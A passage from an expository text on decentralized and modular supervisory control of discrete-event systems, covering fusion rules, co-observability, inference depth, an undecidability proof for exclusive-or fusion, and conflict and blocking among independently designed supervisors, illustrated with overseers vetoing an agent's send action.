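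Rule C, which forbids sending while exactly one of the events has happened, fails under both fusion rules. Under the conjunctive rule, at least one overseer would have to veto sending after *read* alone. But overseer 1 cannot rule out that both events have happened, overseer 2 cannot rule out that neither has, and rule C allows sending in either case. Under the disjunctive rule, at least one overseer would have to approve sending before anything has happened, but overseer 1 cannot rule out that *connect* has happened, and overseer 2 cannot rule out that *read* has.

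We can test each rule quickly on the grid of rows and columns. Under the conjunctive rule, the cells where sending is allowed must form a rectangle, meaning all the cells where a chosen set of rows meets a chosen set of columns. Under the disjunctive rule, the forbidden cells must form a rectangle. Rule B passes the conjunctive test because it allows only one cell, which counts as a rectangle, and rule A passes the disjunctive test because it forbids only one. Rule C fails both tests because it allows two diagonally opposite cells and forbids the other two, and neither pair forms a rectangle.

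### Choosing a rule for each event

Neither fusion rule is stronger than the other, since each can enforce something that the other cannot. According to Ritsuka and Rudie, no one established this until five years after the disjunctive rule appeared. Yoo and Lafortune did so in *A General Architecture for Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2002) by constructing one example for each direction.

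Ritsuka and Rudie's method needs no such examples. They draw a fusion rule as a graph with one node for each combination of local decisions. The colour of a node shows the fused result, and the label on an edge lists the overseers whose decisions differ between its two ends. They prove that rule g can solve every problem that rule f can if and only if there is a map from f's graph into g's that keeps the colour of every node and adds no overseer to any label.

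With two overseers under the conjunctive rule, an event may occur when both enable it, and either can stop it by changing its decision. The disjunctive graph has no node where the event may occur and either overseer alone can stop it. If both enable the event, it may still occur after one changes its decision, and if only one enables it, a change by the other has no effect. So no suitable map leads from the conjunctive graph to the disjunctive one. The same argument, applied to the disjunctive node where both overseers disable the event, rules out a map in the other direction.

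The four situations under rule B, together with what each overseer can tell apart, form exactly the conjunctive graph. So if the overseers are free to choose their reports, any fixed fusion rule for two overseers that can enforce rule B can do everything the conjunctive rule can. The same is true of rule A and the disjunctive rule.

*On the synthesis of safe control policies in decentralized control* describes Yoo and Lafortune's general architecture, in which the designer declares each controllable event either conjunctive or disjunctive. If the agent could also delete files, and deletion had to obey rule B while sending had to obey rule A, the designer would make *delete* conjunctive and *send* disjunctive. For a single event, however, the designer can only choose between conjunctive and disjunctive, so the architecture still cannot enforce rule C.

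### Conditional decisions

Fixing each event as either conjunctive or disjunctive can be too rigid. Suppose each session begins with an announcement, heard by both overseers, of whether it is strict or lenient. Rule B applies in strict sessions and rule A in lenient ones. The overseers fail in lenient sessions if *send* is conjunctive and in strict sessions if it is disjunctive.

In 2004 Yoo and Lafortune therefore added two conditional decisions, "enable if nobody disables" and "disable if nobody enables". These are enough for the mixed case:

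- In a strict session, an overseer who has seen its own event disables *send*. One who has not chooses "enable if nobody disables".
- In a lenient session, an overseer who has not seen its own event enables *send*. One who has chooses "disable if nobody enables".

At the start of a strict session, each overseer enables *send* unless the other disables it. Neither disables it, so the agent may send. After *read*, overseer 1's firm "disable" overrides overseer 2's conditional "enable". In a lenient session after both events, each overseer disables *send* unless the other enables it, and since neither does, the agent may not send. In effect, the overseers use information they both have to switch between the two fusion rules as the session requires.

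An overseer makes such a decision by reasoning about the other overseer. At the start of a strict session, overseer 1 does not know whether the agent has connected, but it knows that if it has, overseer 2 has seen the connection and will disable *send* firmly.

### Inference to greater depth

Kumar and Takai extended this reasoning to any depth in 2007. Each overseer attaches an ambiguity level to its decision. Level 0 means that the decision is unambiguous. Level N means that, for each look-alike that makes the decision ambiguous, some other overseer can decide at level N − 1 or lower. The combined decision is the one with the lowest level.

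The test for whether this works goes through rounds of elimination. Takai and Kumar (2024), in *Nonexistence of Upper Bound to Inferencing Level in Decentralized Discrete Event Control*, define two sets of allowed histories for each controllable event σ. D₀ contains those after which the plant can produce σ but the specification forbids it, and E₀ contains those after which the specification allows it. The later sets are

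- D_{h+1}: the histories in D_h that have a look-alike in E_h for every overseer who controls σ,
- E_{h+1}: the histories in E_h that have a look-alike in D_h for every overseer who controls σ.

Each round removes the histories that some overseer can now decide. A specification is N-inference-observable if, for every controllable event, D_{N+1} or E_{N+1} is empty. Overseers who use N levels of inference can exactly enforce a prefix-closed specification if and only if it is controllable and N-inference-observable. This condition is the same as the one for the general architecture when N = 0 and the one for conditional decisions when N = 1.

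In the example with strict and lenient sessions, the first round leaves one situation in each set, if histories that differ only in earlier sends count as one. D₁ still contains the lenient session in which both events have happened, and E₁ still contains the strict session in which neither has. Both overseers heard the announcement, so neither confuses these two situations, and the second round empties both sets. One level of inference is therefore necessary and sufficient.

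Takai and Kumar prove that no fixed depth is enough for every problem. They keep one finite plant and construct a series of specifications K₁, K₂, K₃ and so on, where K_N needs N levels and cannot do with fewer. (These are unrelated to the compromises K₁ and K₂ of the send example.) Both overseers see the first event, which is d or e, and both control the contested event c. Apart from these, overseer 1 sees a and a′, and overseer 2 sees b and b′. For the second specification, the histories that begin with d form a chain:

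dab′ — da — d — db — dba′

Each history looks like its neighbour to one of the overseers. For instance, overseer 1 cannot tell "dab′" from "da", because it doesn't see b′. Along the chain, the specification alternately allows and forbids c. At each end one overseer is sure, so level 0 settles the ends, level 1 settles "da" and "db", and level 2 settles "d" in the middle. The chain for K_N has 2N + 1 histories. A second chain, beginning with e, reverses the permissions so that a fixed default cannot settle the middle early. Takai and Kumar conclude that designers must fix the depth in advance according to the available computing power.

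Inference works on these chains because they have ends. Under rule C, the look-alikes form a ring:

neither — only *connect* — both — only *read* — neither

Overseer 1 cannot tell "neither" from "only *connect*", or "both" from "only *read*". Overseer 2 cannot tell "only *connect*" from "both", or "only *read*" from "neither". These pairs link the four situations in a ring, and sending is alternately allowed and forbidden around it. To each overseer, every situation where sending is allowed therefore looks the same as one where it is forbidden. The first round of elimination removes none of the four, so every later round starts with the same four and removes none either. Some longer histories are eliminated. For example, if the agent sends after both events, overseer 1 can infer from that permitted *send* that *connect* has happened. But this does not help with the first *send*, so rule C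 fails at any depth of inference.

### What the overseers need to know

The interpretation of co-observability in terms of knowledge also applies to the other fusion rules and makes it easier to see how much each rule requires.

Ricker and Rudie reached their version for the conjunctive rule on the third attempt. They first required that, for every event, at least one overseer who can control it knows whether it is allowed, but this is too strong. In their counterexample, one overseer disables an event after seeing α, and the other disables it after seeing β twice. The event is allowed at the start, but neither overseer knows this because each must consider what the other may have seen. The team still succeeds because both enable the event by default. Rule B works in the same way.

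The second attempt required knowledge only where an event is forbidden, but this still included events that could not happen at that point anyway. The final condition applies only where an event is both possible and forbidden, and requires at least one overseer with control over the event to know to disable it. Under the disjunctive rule, at least one overseer with control must instead know that an event is allowed whenever it is.

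Under the conjunctive rule, an "enable" decision can mean either that the overseer knows the event is allowed or that it doesn't know and lets the event pass. Ritsuka and Rudie separate these into two decisions and show that the resulting architecture can do exactly what the original can. The separation lets a designer see whether an overseer that enabled an event knew it was allowed.

In *Do What You Know*, Ritsuka and Rudie (2021) express conditional decisions in terms of knowledge, with each line of the solvability condition matching one line of the overseers' instructions. If the condition fails, the designer can see which knowledge is missing and revise the requirements accordingly. They also note that an overseer whose decision is "don't know" may still know something useful. For example, at the start of a strict session, overseer 1 doesn't know whether sending is allowed, but it knows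 that if sending is forbidden, overseer 2 knows that it is.

Under rule C, the overseers lack even this second-hand knowledge. Suppose nothing has happened. Overseer 1 considers it possible that the agent has connected, which would make sending forbidden. If it had, overseer 2 would not know that sending was forbidden, because it would consider it possible that the agent had also read the file. Together the overseers have all the information they need, since overseer 1 knows about *read* and overseer 2 knows about *connect*.

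### At least one can tell

All the arrangements so far include something that combines the decisions, even if it is only a rule that allows an event when no overseer objects. Tripakis and Rudie (2021), in *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems*, ask what is possible without any fusion rule or central decision point. Their condition, "at least one can tell", requires that after every history at least one observer knows whether the history is good or bad.

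They prove this equivalent to the existence of observers who answer "yes", "no" or "don't know" under two constraints. No observer ever gives a wrong "yes" or "no", and after every history at least one gives a definite answer. The condition is the same as requiring both of the following:

- If every observer has a good look-alike of a history, the history is good.
- If every observer has a bad look-alike of a history, the history is bad.

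The first requirement resembles co-observability, and the second resembles its disjunctive counterpart. In the send example, call a history good if the agent may send next. Rule A then fails the first requirement because, after both events, no observer can tell that it forbids sending. Rule B fails the second because, before either event, no observer can tell that it allows sending. Each rule needs a convention for what an observer's silence means, and the fusion rule supplies it.

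The compromise in which the overseers take turns does satisfy the condition, because the overseer whose turn it is can always tell.

Tripakis and Rudie show that an algorithm can test the condition. If the automaton for all possible histories has p states, the automaton for the good ones has m states, and there are n observers, the test takes time of order p^(n+2) · m^(n+1). When the condition holds, each observer needs only finite memory. It runs two automata side by side, one recognising the observations that good histories can produce and the other those that bad histories can produce. The observer answers "yes" if only the first automaton accepts what the observer has seen, "no" if only the second does, and "don't know" otherwise.

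Without a central point, observers can be unable to tell good histories from bad ones. In one example, the possible histories consist of any number of "ab" pairs followed by any number of extra b's, and the good ones have no extra b's. One observer sees only the a's and the other only the b's. Someone who received both counts could always tell whether a history was good by comparing them. After "abb", which is bad, the first observer cannot exclude "ab" and the second cannot exclude "abab", both of which are good.

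### Enforcing rule C

Rule C needs a fusion rule that uses the overseers' combined information. In one approach, each overseer reports its state estimate, the set of plant states that fit what it has seen, and the fusion centre intersects these sets. If only *read* has occurred, overseer 1 reports {only *read*, both} and overseer 2 reports {neither, only *read*}. The only state in both sets is "only *read*", so the centre disables *send*. The intersection also contains exactly one state in each of the other three situations. The centre can look that state up in the table for any rule, so this method enforces rules A, B and C.

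Intersecting the estimates does not always recover everything that the overseers know jointly. A state can appear in both estimates because one history that leads there fits the first overseer's view and another fits the second's, even if no single history fits both. In the example with the a's and b's, the state reached by matched pairs is in both estimates after "abb", in one because of "ab" and in the other because of "abab". Comparing the two counts would exclude that state, but intersecting the estimates does not.

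Yin reports that the intersection-based and inference-based architectures are incomparable, and Takai and Yamamoto find the same for fault diagnosis. In *A General Architecture for Intersection-Based Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Hayano and Takai (2024) classify the existing intersection-based architecture as anti-permissive. They add a permissive counterpart and combine the two, much as Yoo and Lafortune combined the conjunctive and disjunctive rules.

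A single bit from each overseer is also enough to enforce Rule C. Overseer 1 reports 1 until it sees *read*, and 0 from then on. Overseer 2 reports 0 until it sees *connect*, and 1 from then on. The fusion centre takes the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two reports, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree, and enables *send* when the result is 1.

| What has happened so far | Overseer 1 | Overseer 2 | Exclusive-or | Result |
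|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 0 | 1 | may send |
| only *read* | 0 | 0 | 0 | no sending |
| only *connect* | 1 | 1 | 0 | no sending |
| both | 0 | 1 | 1 | may send |

An overseer's bit has meaning only in combination with the other's, so it is not a vote. If 1 meant "enable", the centre's exclusive-or rule would block *send* even when both overseers wanted to allow it. Yin suggests that this is why researchers have usually not considered exclusive-or.

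The exclusive-or is no stronger than the older rules overall, because it fails on rules A and B. Before any *send*, each overseer has two possible reports, one for each thing it may have seen. Each report counts in two of the four situations, so the exclusive-or must allow sending in an even number of them. Rule A allows sending in three situations and rule B in one, so no choice of reports can produce either.

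In *Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Khoumsi and Chakib propose another alternative to inference, which is to run several simpler architectures in parallel. For example, two conjunctive architectures can together implement rule C. One enables *send* when neither event has happened, the other enables it when both have, and the agent may send whenever either architecture enables it.

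| How the decisions combine | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| conjunctive | fails | works | fails |
| disjunctive | works | fails | fails |
| inference, at any depth | works | works | fails |
| exclusive-or | fails | fails | works |
| intersection of state estimates | works | works | works |

### No algorithm for exclusive-or

The right reports under exclusive-or are easy to find for the send example, but in June 2026 Yin proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether such reports exist. In Yin's problem, two overseers each send one bit to a fusion centre without memory, which always combines the bits by exclusive-or. The inputs are a finite plant, the events that each overseer sees, and a target set of histories that a finite automaton can recognise. The question is whether the overseers can choose their reports so that the result is 1 exactly for the histories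 in the target set. Earlier undecidability results let each overseer send its whole observation history, whereas Yin's holds even when each sends a single bit.

The proof starts from the Thue word problem, which Emil Post showed to be undecidable in 1947. A Thue system is a finite alphabet with a finite list of replacement rules that work in both directions. For instance, if the rules are ab ↔ ba and c ↔ bb, then "abc" can become "bac" and then "babb". The word problem asks whether the rules can turn a given word α into another given word β.

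Yin turns each such question into a plant. The first event, which neither overseer sees, selects one of several branches. Each branch then spells out one word in letters that only overseer 1 sees and another in letters that only overseer 2 sees. An end marker that both see completes the history. The branches are of three kinds:

1. **Identity.** Both overseers see the same word w, which can be any word at all, and the result must be 0. Exclusive-or gives 0 only if the reports agree, so both overseers must give w the same label. Call this label C(w).
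2. **Rewriting.** There is one such branch for each replacement rule ℓ ↔ r. Overseer 1 sees xℓy and overseer 2 sees xry, where x and y can be any words. The result must again be 0, so C(xℓy) = C(xry). A single replacement therefore never changes a word's label, and neither does any sequence of replacements.
3. **Target.** Overseer 1 sees α and overseer 2 sees β. The result must be 1, so C(α) ≠ C(β).

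Suitable reports exist if and only if the rules cannot turn α into β. If the rules can turn α into β, the rewriting branches force the two words to have the same label, while the target branch forces them to have different labels. Otherwise, the overseers can meet every requirement by giving the label 0 to every word reachable from α and 1 to all others. An algorithm that decided whether suitable reports exist would therefore solve the Thue word problem, which is undecidable.

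In this construction, each overseer's report can be any function of what that overseer has seen, even one that no computer could calculate. An overseer using the labelling above would have to work out whether each word it saw was reachable from α.

Yin extends the result to supervisory control by adding one event that both overseers control and that can happen after any history. The specification allows it only after histories in the target set, and all other events are uncontrollable. Deciding whether to enable the new event is then the same problem as before. Similar constructions show that no algorithm can decide whether suitable reports exist for detecting a hidden fault within a bounded delay, or for predicting a fault.

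The proof does not work for "and" or "or". Under "and", a result of 0 only means that the two reports are not both 1. The overseers may still label the same word differently, so the identity branch no longer produces a common label C(w). Under "or", a result of 0 forces both reports to be 0 for every word, including α and β. The target branch then can't produce a 1, whether or not the rules can turn α into β, so the plant can't be used to decide the word problem.

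The conjunctive and disjunctive rules are both monotone: changing a report from 0 to 1 can never change the result from 1 to 0. Each therefore has a natural default. Under the conjunctive rule, if any policy enforces the specification, the permissive default does too, so a test only has to check that policy. With exclusive-or, the effect of changing one report depends on the other report, so neither value is always the cautious one and there is no single policy to check.

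Yin leaves open exactly which properties of a fusion rule make the problem decidable. Limiting each overseer to a fixed amount of memory is a practical restriction that makes the problem decidable, because there are then only finitely many pairs of policies and a program could in principle try them all. But the number of pairs grows too quickly for this to work on large systems.

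## Conflict and blocking between independently designed supervisors

Overseers can also fail together even when none of them lacks information. In modular control, each supervisor enforces its own rule, and supervisors that work perfectly alone can halt the plant when they run together. Wonham and colleagues call such supervisors "myopic" because their design ignores how they interact.

In the examples below, a single veto stops an event, and every supervisor sees every event unless the text says otherwise.

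### Nonconflicting specifications

Let M₁ and M₂ be two specifications for the same plant, each a set of allowed finished tasks. They are nonconflicting if

pre(M₁ ∩ M₂) = pre(M₁) ∩ pre(M₂).

The right side contains every history that has a completion in M₁ and a completion, possibly a different one, in M₂. The left side contains the histories with at least one completion that satisfies both specifications. Every history on the left is also on the right, so M₁ and M₂ conflict exactly when the right side contains a history that the left side does not. *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) states the condition for three or more specifications, with the intersection on each side taken over all of them.

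A single event is enough to cause a conflict. Masopust's *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control* gives two nonblocking automata that can both perform the event a, after which their parallel composition can never reach a marked state. For example, suppose their marked languages are M₁, which contains only "a", and M₂, which contains only "aa". No sequence satisfies both, because the task is finished after one a under M₁ but needs another a under M₂.

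In *On the Set of Certain Conflicts of a Given Language*, Malik describes conflict by its effect at run time, when two processes get trapped, either waiting (deadlock) or running endlessly (livelock), and can never complete their common task.

Adding a supervisor cannot break a rule that only forbids behavior, because an extra veto cannot make a forbidden event possible. It can break the guarantee that the system is able to finish, which requires *some* path to a marked state from *every* reachable state, because one more veto may remove the last such path. Malik notes that many standard techniques for simplifying a model before checking it do not work for properties that combine "every" and "some" in this way.

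### The modular theorem

The central theorem of modular control dates from 1988. Ramadge and Wonham's survey states it in three parts, in which sup(M) stands for the largest controllable part of M:

1. **Running together.** If two nonblocking supervisors run together, the plant produces exactly the histories that both allow and finishes exactly the tasks that both allow. The joint system is nonblocking if and only if their two sets of finished tasks are nonconflicting.
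2. **Enforceability.** If M₁ and M₂ are nonconflicting, and each is controllable and closed with respect to the plant's marking, then M₁ ∩ M₂ has both properties too.
3. **Optimality.** If sup(M₁) and sup(M₂) are nonconflicting, then sup(M₁) ∩ sup(M₂) = sup(M₁ ∩ M₂).

The optimality result matters most in practice. Designers can compute a supervisor for each specification separately and run them all at the same time. If the supervisors don't conflict, the plant can do exactly what the best central design would allow. The supervisors in Ramadge and Wonham's factory don't conflict, so a few small ones could replace the central one there.

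A nonblocking supervisor that enforces M₁ allows exactly the histories in pre(M₁), and likewise for M₂. Together, the two supervisors allow the histories in pre(M₁) ∩ pre(M₂) and can finish the tasks in M₁ ∩ M₂. The joint system is therefore nonblocking exactly when pre(M₁ ∩ M₂) equals pre(M₁) ∩ pre(M₂), which is the definition of M₁ and M₂ being nonconflicting.

To check whether M₁ ∩ M₂ is enforceable, suppose the plant produces a history in pre(M₁ ∩ M₂) and then an uncontrollable event occurs. Because M₁ and M₂ are each controllable, the longer history is still in both pre(M₁) and pre(M₂). If the specifications are nonconflicting, it is also in pre(M₁ ∩ M₂). If they conflict, the longer history may have a completion in M₁ and another in M₂, but none in both.

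Optimality means that sup(M₁) ∩ sup(M₂) equals sup(M₁ ∩ M₂). With or without a conflict, sup(M₁ ∩ M₂) lies inside both sup(M₁) and sup(M₂), because it is a controllable part of both M₁ and M₂. The reverse inclusion depends on the enforceability result, which shows that sup(M₁) ∩ sup(M₂) is controllable. Since this set also lies inside M₁ ∩ M₂, it lies inside sup(M₁ ∩ M₂).

It follows that conflicting supervisors are too permissive, although a halted system looks like one with too many vetoes. They allow every event sequence that the central design would allow, but also some that lead to blocking. An earlier veto would have prevented the blocking.

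A central designer finds such vetoes by working on the joint model. Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The two must never be in the same room, and it must always be possible for both to return to their starting rooms. The designer deletes every joint position where they meet or from which they can no longer return. Because one of the cat's doors cannot be closed, the designer then computes the largest controllable part of what remains. Under the resulting supervisor, when either animal leaves its starting room, the other stays shut in its own. Someone designing a supervisor for only one requirement never builds the joint model, so they cannot notice positions that are traps only because of another requirement.

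### Rules with no common finish

In the simplest conflicts, no sequence of events satisfies both rules.

Suppose a change to some software needs a scan and an approval. Each can happen once, in either order, and the task is finished when both have happened. Reviewer 1 wants the approver to know the result of the scan, and so vetoes *approve* until *scan* has happened. Reviewer 2 doesn't want to spend scans on changes that the approver may reject, and so vetoes *scan* until *approve* has happened. Each reviewer alone leaves one way to finish:

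M₁ = {"*scan*, *approve*"}, M₂ = {"*approve*, *scan*"}.

Together, the two supervisors disable both events at the start, which causes a deadlock. The empty history is the only prefix that M₁ and M₂ share, so pre(M₁) ∩ pre(M₂) = {ε}. But M₁ ∩ M₂ is empty, so its prefix closure is also empty.

A livelock is harder to notice. Suppose an agent is preparing a document for release. Supervisor 1 allows *release* only if nobody has edited the document since the last scan. Supervisor 2 allows it only if the document contains a note quoting the last scan. Adding the note is an edit, so the two supervisors never allow *release* at the same time. The agent can always scan, and after the first scan it can always add a note, but it can never finish the task because that requires releasing the document.

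| Situation | Supervisor 1 | Supervisor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| no scan yet | vetoes *release* | vetoes *release* |
| scanned, no note since | allows *release* | vetoes *release* |
| note added since the last scan | vetoes *release* | allows *release* |

The agent can finish with "*scan*, *release*" under supervisor 1 alone and with "*scan*, *note*, *release*" under supervisor 2 alone. Under both, it can keep scanning and adding notes forever, but it can never release the document. Each new scan satisfies supervisor 1 but makes the note out of date, and each new note satisfies supervisor 2 but makes the scan out of date, so an agent that kept retrying would always seem to be one step from success. A test that looks only for deadlocks would miss this, because the agent can always act.

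Adding another supervisor cannot repair either of these conflicts, because a supervisor can only remove behaviour and M₁ ∩ M₂ already contains no finished task. Somebody has to change a rule or what counts as finished. For the document, supervisor 1 could ignore edits that only add a scan note, or supervisor 2 could accept a note in a separate file. For the software change, one of the two reviewers has to yield to the other.

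### Conflicts that an added supervisor can avoid

Other rules are compatible but can still leave the plant stuck if events happen in an unlucky order. Suppose an agent runs two subtasks, X and Y, that both need exclusive use of the same two files, each protected by a lock. X takes lock A and then lock B, while Y takes lock B and then lock A. Each subtask frees both locks when it finishes. One supervisor ensures that only one subtask at a time holds lock A, and another does the same for lock B. The job is finished when both subtasks are.

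Each subtask goes through four stages, so there are 16 joint states:

| | Y not started | Y holds B | Y holds both | Y finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X not started** | can finish | can finish | can finish | can finish |
| **X holds A** | can finish | stuck | forbidden | can finish |
| **X holds both** | can finish | forbidden | forbidden | can finish |
| **X finished** | can finish | can finish | can finish | job finished |

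If X has taken lock A and Y has taken lock B, the supervisor for lock B stops X from taking B and the supervisor for lock A stops Y from taking A, so neither can continue. Neither supervisor alone would cause this deadlock. If only lock A were supervised, X could also take B, finish, and free A for Y.

There are 20 ways to interleave the six steps of the two subtasks. Each supervisor alone allows five of them, but only two are allowed by both, those in which one subtask finishes before the other starts. The conflict arises only when the first two events are X taking A and Y taking B, in either order. A third supervisor can prevent this by stopping Y from starting while X holds only A, and stopping X from starting while Y holds only B. The subtasks then run one after the other. *Markov Clustering based Fully Automated Nonblocking Hierarchical Supervisory Control* (2025) calls such an added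 supervisor a coordinator, which is the usual name.

The added veto has to come before the system gets stuck, sometimes well before. Malik defines the "certain conflicts" of a component as the behaviours that are sure to end in conflict if the rest of the system ever allows them. The example is a faulty model of a car's central locking system, with 54 components and about 750 million reachable states. Two of these components, one of them a timer, are each nonblocking but get stuck together. The events *timer* and *reset* lead them into the stuck state, and no other component prevents either event. Conflict is therefore certain as soon as the system allows an event called *cmd*, before *timer* or *reset* happens. A check showed that the system could allow *cmd* after only one other event. The modellers had caused the problem by forgetting the timer's reset event when they modelled the rest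 of the car.

A common finish is necessary for avoiding a conflict, but it is not sufficient. Suppose that every software change starts with a label, *routine* or *urgent*, and that the two reviewers insist on their opposite orders only for urgent changes. For routine changes they accept either order, so M₁ and M₂ share two finished tasks:

M₁ ∩ M₂ = {"*routine*, *scan*, *approve*", "*routine*, *approve*, *scan*"}.

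A supervisor that can disable the *urgent* label can avoid the conflict by disabling it. But if the label comes from outside and is uncontrollable, the plant can always begin with *urgent*, and after that the reviewers have no common way to finish. A controllable part of M₁ ∩ M₂ would have to include some continuation after *urgent*. None exists, so sup(M₁ ∩ M₂) is empty, even though M₁ and M₂ are each controllable and each reviewer alone could handle every change. The enforceability result fails for conflicting specifications at this step.

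A conflict is avoidable exactly when sup(M₁ ∩ M₂) contains at least one finished task. The same two rules may meet this condition in one plant but not in another, depending on which events the supervisors can stop.

### Rules that cannot conflict

If every state of the plant is marked, specifications that only forbid events never conflict in this sense. Such specifications are prefix-closed, and Ramadge and Wonham note that any two prefix-closed languages are nonconflicting. If M₁ and M₂ each contain all their own prefixes, so does M₁ ∩ M₂, and both sides of the definition equal M₁ ∩ M₂. The supervisors for rules A and C in the send example can therefore run together without blocking. The optimality result also holds for prefix-closed specifications without a further check.

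However, this is small comfort, because a system that does nothing also satisfies every such specification. Take the two reviewers again and mark every state of the plant, including the one where nothing has happened yet. Their specifications become

M₁ = {ε, "*scan*", "*scan*, *approve*"}, M₂ = {ε, "*approve*", "*approve*, *scan*"}.

These are nonconflicting, with M₁ ∩ M₂ = {ε}. The reviewers still veto both events at the start, so nothing happens, but in the theory this standstill now counts as a finished task.

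Wonham and colleagues explain that the founders of the theory required a supervisor to be as permissive as its specification allows, to exclude supervisors that simply disable everything. That requirement doesn't help here, because the most permissive central supervisor for both rules also allows only the empty history. The two reviewers therefore match the best central design. Permissiveness keeps a supervisor from disabling more than its rules require, but only the marked states express that something has to get done, so a model in which every state is marked can't reveal a conflict.

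Supervised components also cannot conflict if they share no events. Masopust notes the well-known result that nonblocking automata with no shared events remain nonblocking when they run together, because each can follow its own path to a marked state without interference from the others. The subtasks with the locks share no events either, but the lock supervisors connect them by restricting events of both subtasks.

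### Conflicts among three supervisors

A designer can test each supervisor alone and every pair together, but the full set of supervisors can still block even if every test succeeds.

Suppose an agent has to deliver a report and can do so by email, by upload or through a shared folder. Supervisor 1 vetoes email, supervisor 2 vetoes uploads and supervisor 3 vetoes the shared folder, each for a separate reason.

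| Supervisors running | Ways left to deliver |
|---|---|
| 1 | upload, folder |
| 2 | email, folder |
| 3 | email, upload |
| 1 and 2 | folder |
| 1 and 3 | upload |
| 2 and 3 | email |
| 1, 2 and 3 | none |

Every pair of supervisors is nonconflicting. For instance, the only histories that supervisors 1 and 2 both allow are the empty one and "*folder*", and both lead to the common finish "*folder*". With all three supervisors, the empty history has no common finish, so the agent deadlocks before it does anything. The same construction works for any n supervisors and n ways to finish. Every group of n − 1 supervisors leaves one way open, so testing every smaller group would still miss the conflict.

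No added supervisor can repair this conflict, but avoidable conflicts can also involve three supervisors. Suppose three subtasks share three locks: X takes A and then B, Y takes B and then C, and Z takes C and then A. If supervisors guard only two of the locks, some subtask can always continue. With A and B guarded, for example, Y never has to wait for C, so it finishes and frees B for X, which then finishes and frees A for Z. With all three locks guarded, each subtask may take its first lock and then wait for the lock that the next subtask holds, so none can continue. As with two locks, running the subtasks one after the other avoids the problem.

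Testing pairs can also reveal a conflict that the full set of supervisors doesn't have. The supervisors for locks A and B conflict as a pair, but they form a nonconflicting set with the coordinator that keeps X and Y apart. Whether a pair conflicts therefore doesn't determine whether a larger set containing it does.

In *A survey on compositional algorithms for verification and synthesis in supervisory control*, Malik, Mohajerani and Fabian (2023) stress that verification depends on the composed system, even when the model is split into components. Analysts can use Malik's certain conflicts to find a fault by examining a few components, as in the central locking system. But proving that a system has no conflict still requires combining all the components, possibly in simplified form, which takes a lot of computation for large systems.

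### Where decentralized and modular control coincide

Co-observability concerns what overseers know, while nonconflict concerns whether the system can still finish its task under all their rules. Seow's 2025 paper, *Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems in Canonical Temporal Logic*, identifies where decentralized and modular control coincide. In short, decentralized control under co-observability is modular control by overseers with partial views, coordinated only by the fusion rule.

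Seow writes specifications in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds always, eventually or previously during a run. A specification has a safety rule, which must always hold, and a set of marker conditions, each of which must come true infinitely often. This is stronger than nonblocking, which requires only that the plant can always reach a marked state, even if it never does. For example, an agent that can release a document could still scan it forever. To guarantee progress, Seow's model includes fair events, which must eventually occur if they remain possible or keep becoming possible.

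Under the conjunctive rule, Seow's version of co-observability has two requirements:

- The common safety rule is equivalent to a set of local rules, one for each overseer, that must all hold.
- Whenever a controllable event would break the common rule, at least one overseer that controls the event can tell from its own observations that the event would break its local rule.

Rule B in the send example meets both. It forbids sending once *read* or *connect* has happened, which is equivalent to two local rules: overseer 1 forbids sending after *read*, and overseer 2 forbids sending after *connect*. Each overseer sees every event in its own rule. If two designers had written these local rules separately, as in modular control, they would have produced the same pair of supervisors.

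Seow's example, adapted from Rudie and Wonham, has six states. The common rule forbids the plant to enter state 4 directly from state 1 or state 2. One overseer's local rule covers the step from state 1, and the other's covers the step from state 2. Each overseer sees and controls the event that would break its own rule. Both also control a third event, which neither sees and which leads to the marked state. Neither has to disable this third event, because it never breaks the common rule.

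The correspondence extends to other fusion rules. Under the disjunctive rule, an event needs to satisfy only one of the local rules. Rule A forbids sending only after both *read* and *connect*, so it permits a *send* if at least one of them has not happened. This fits the disjunctive pattern, with the same two local rules as rule B, and an overseer that has not seen its own event can determine that its local rule permits sending. Seow's general condition, universal co-observability, covers any combination of local rules by "and" and "or", and corresponds to the parallel architectures of Khoumsi and Chakib.

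Supervisors can conflict even when their common rule is co-observable. Seow's existence theorem also requires a form of controllability that includes the supervised plant being able to keep meeting its marker conditions. The common rule must satisfy this condition, but the local rules need not satisfy it individually. The two reviewers who want opposite orders see everything, so the rule that combines their demands is co-observable. But that rule leaves no way to reach a marked state, so it fails the controllability condition and the theorem does not apply. A designer who starts from a common rule can discover this failure before splitting the rule up, but designers who start from separate rules may never have written down the common rule they would need to check.

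The correspondence is also limited to overseers that watch the same plant, each through its own view. Supervisors that enforce local rules on separate subsystems often need a coordinator, and Seow explains that a fusion rule cannot replace it because the rule has no memory. A fusion rule always gives the same result for the same current decisions, whereas whether a coordinator enables an event depends on the state that the subsystems have reached together.

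In the two-lock example, both lock supervisors let Y take lock B before either subtask has started, and Y can safely do so. After X has taken lock A, both supervisors still let Y take B because B is free, but now Y must wait. If each supervisor reports only whether its own rule allows the event, any fusion rule receives two approvals in both situations, so it cannot allow the event in the first and stop it in the second.

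## How hard it is to check that overseers fit together

For finite models, a program can test overseers for co-observability or conflict by searching their joint states. But the number of joint states can grow exponentially with the number of overseers. No known test avoids this growth on every system, and probably none exists. Many practical systems are much easier to check than the worst case.

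### Classes of difficulty

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how much time or memory a program needs to answer them as the input grows. P contains questions a program can answer in polynomial time, such as time proportional to the square or cube of the input's length. NP contains those for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. PSPACE contains those that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take. NL is a small class inside P whose questions need very little memory beyond the input. A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly on every input, however much time and memory the program has.

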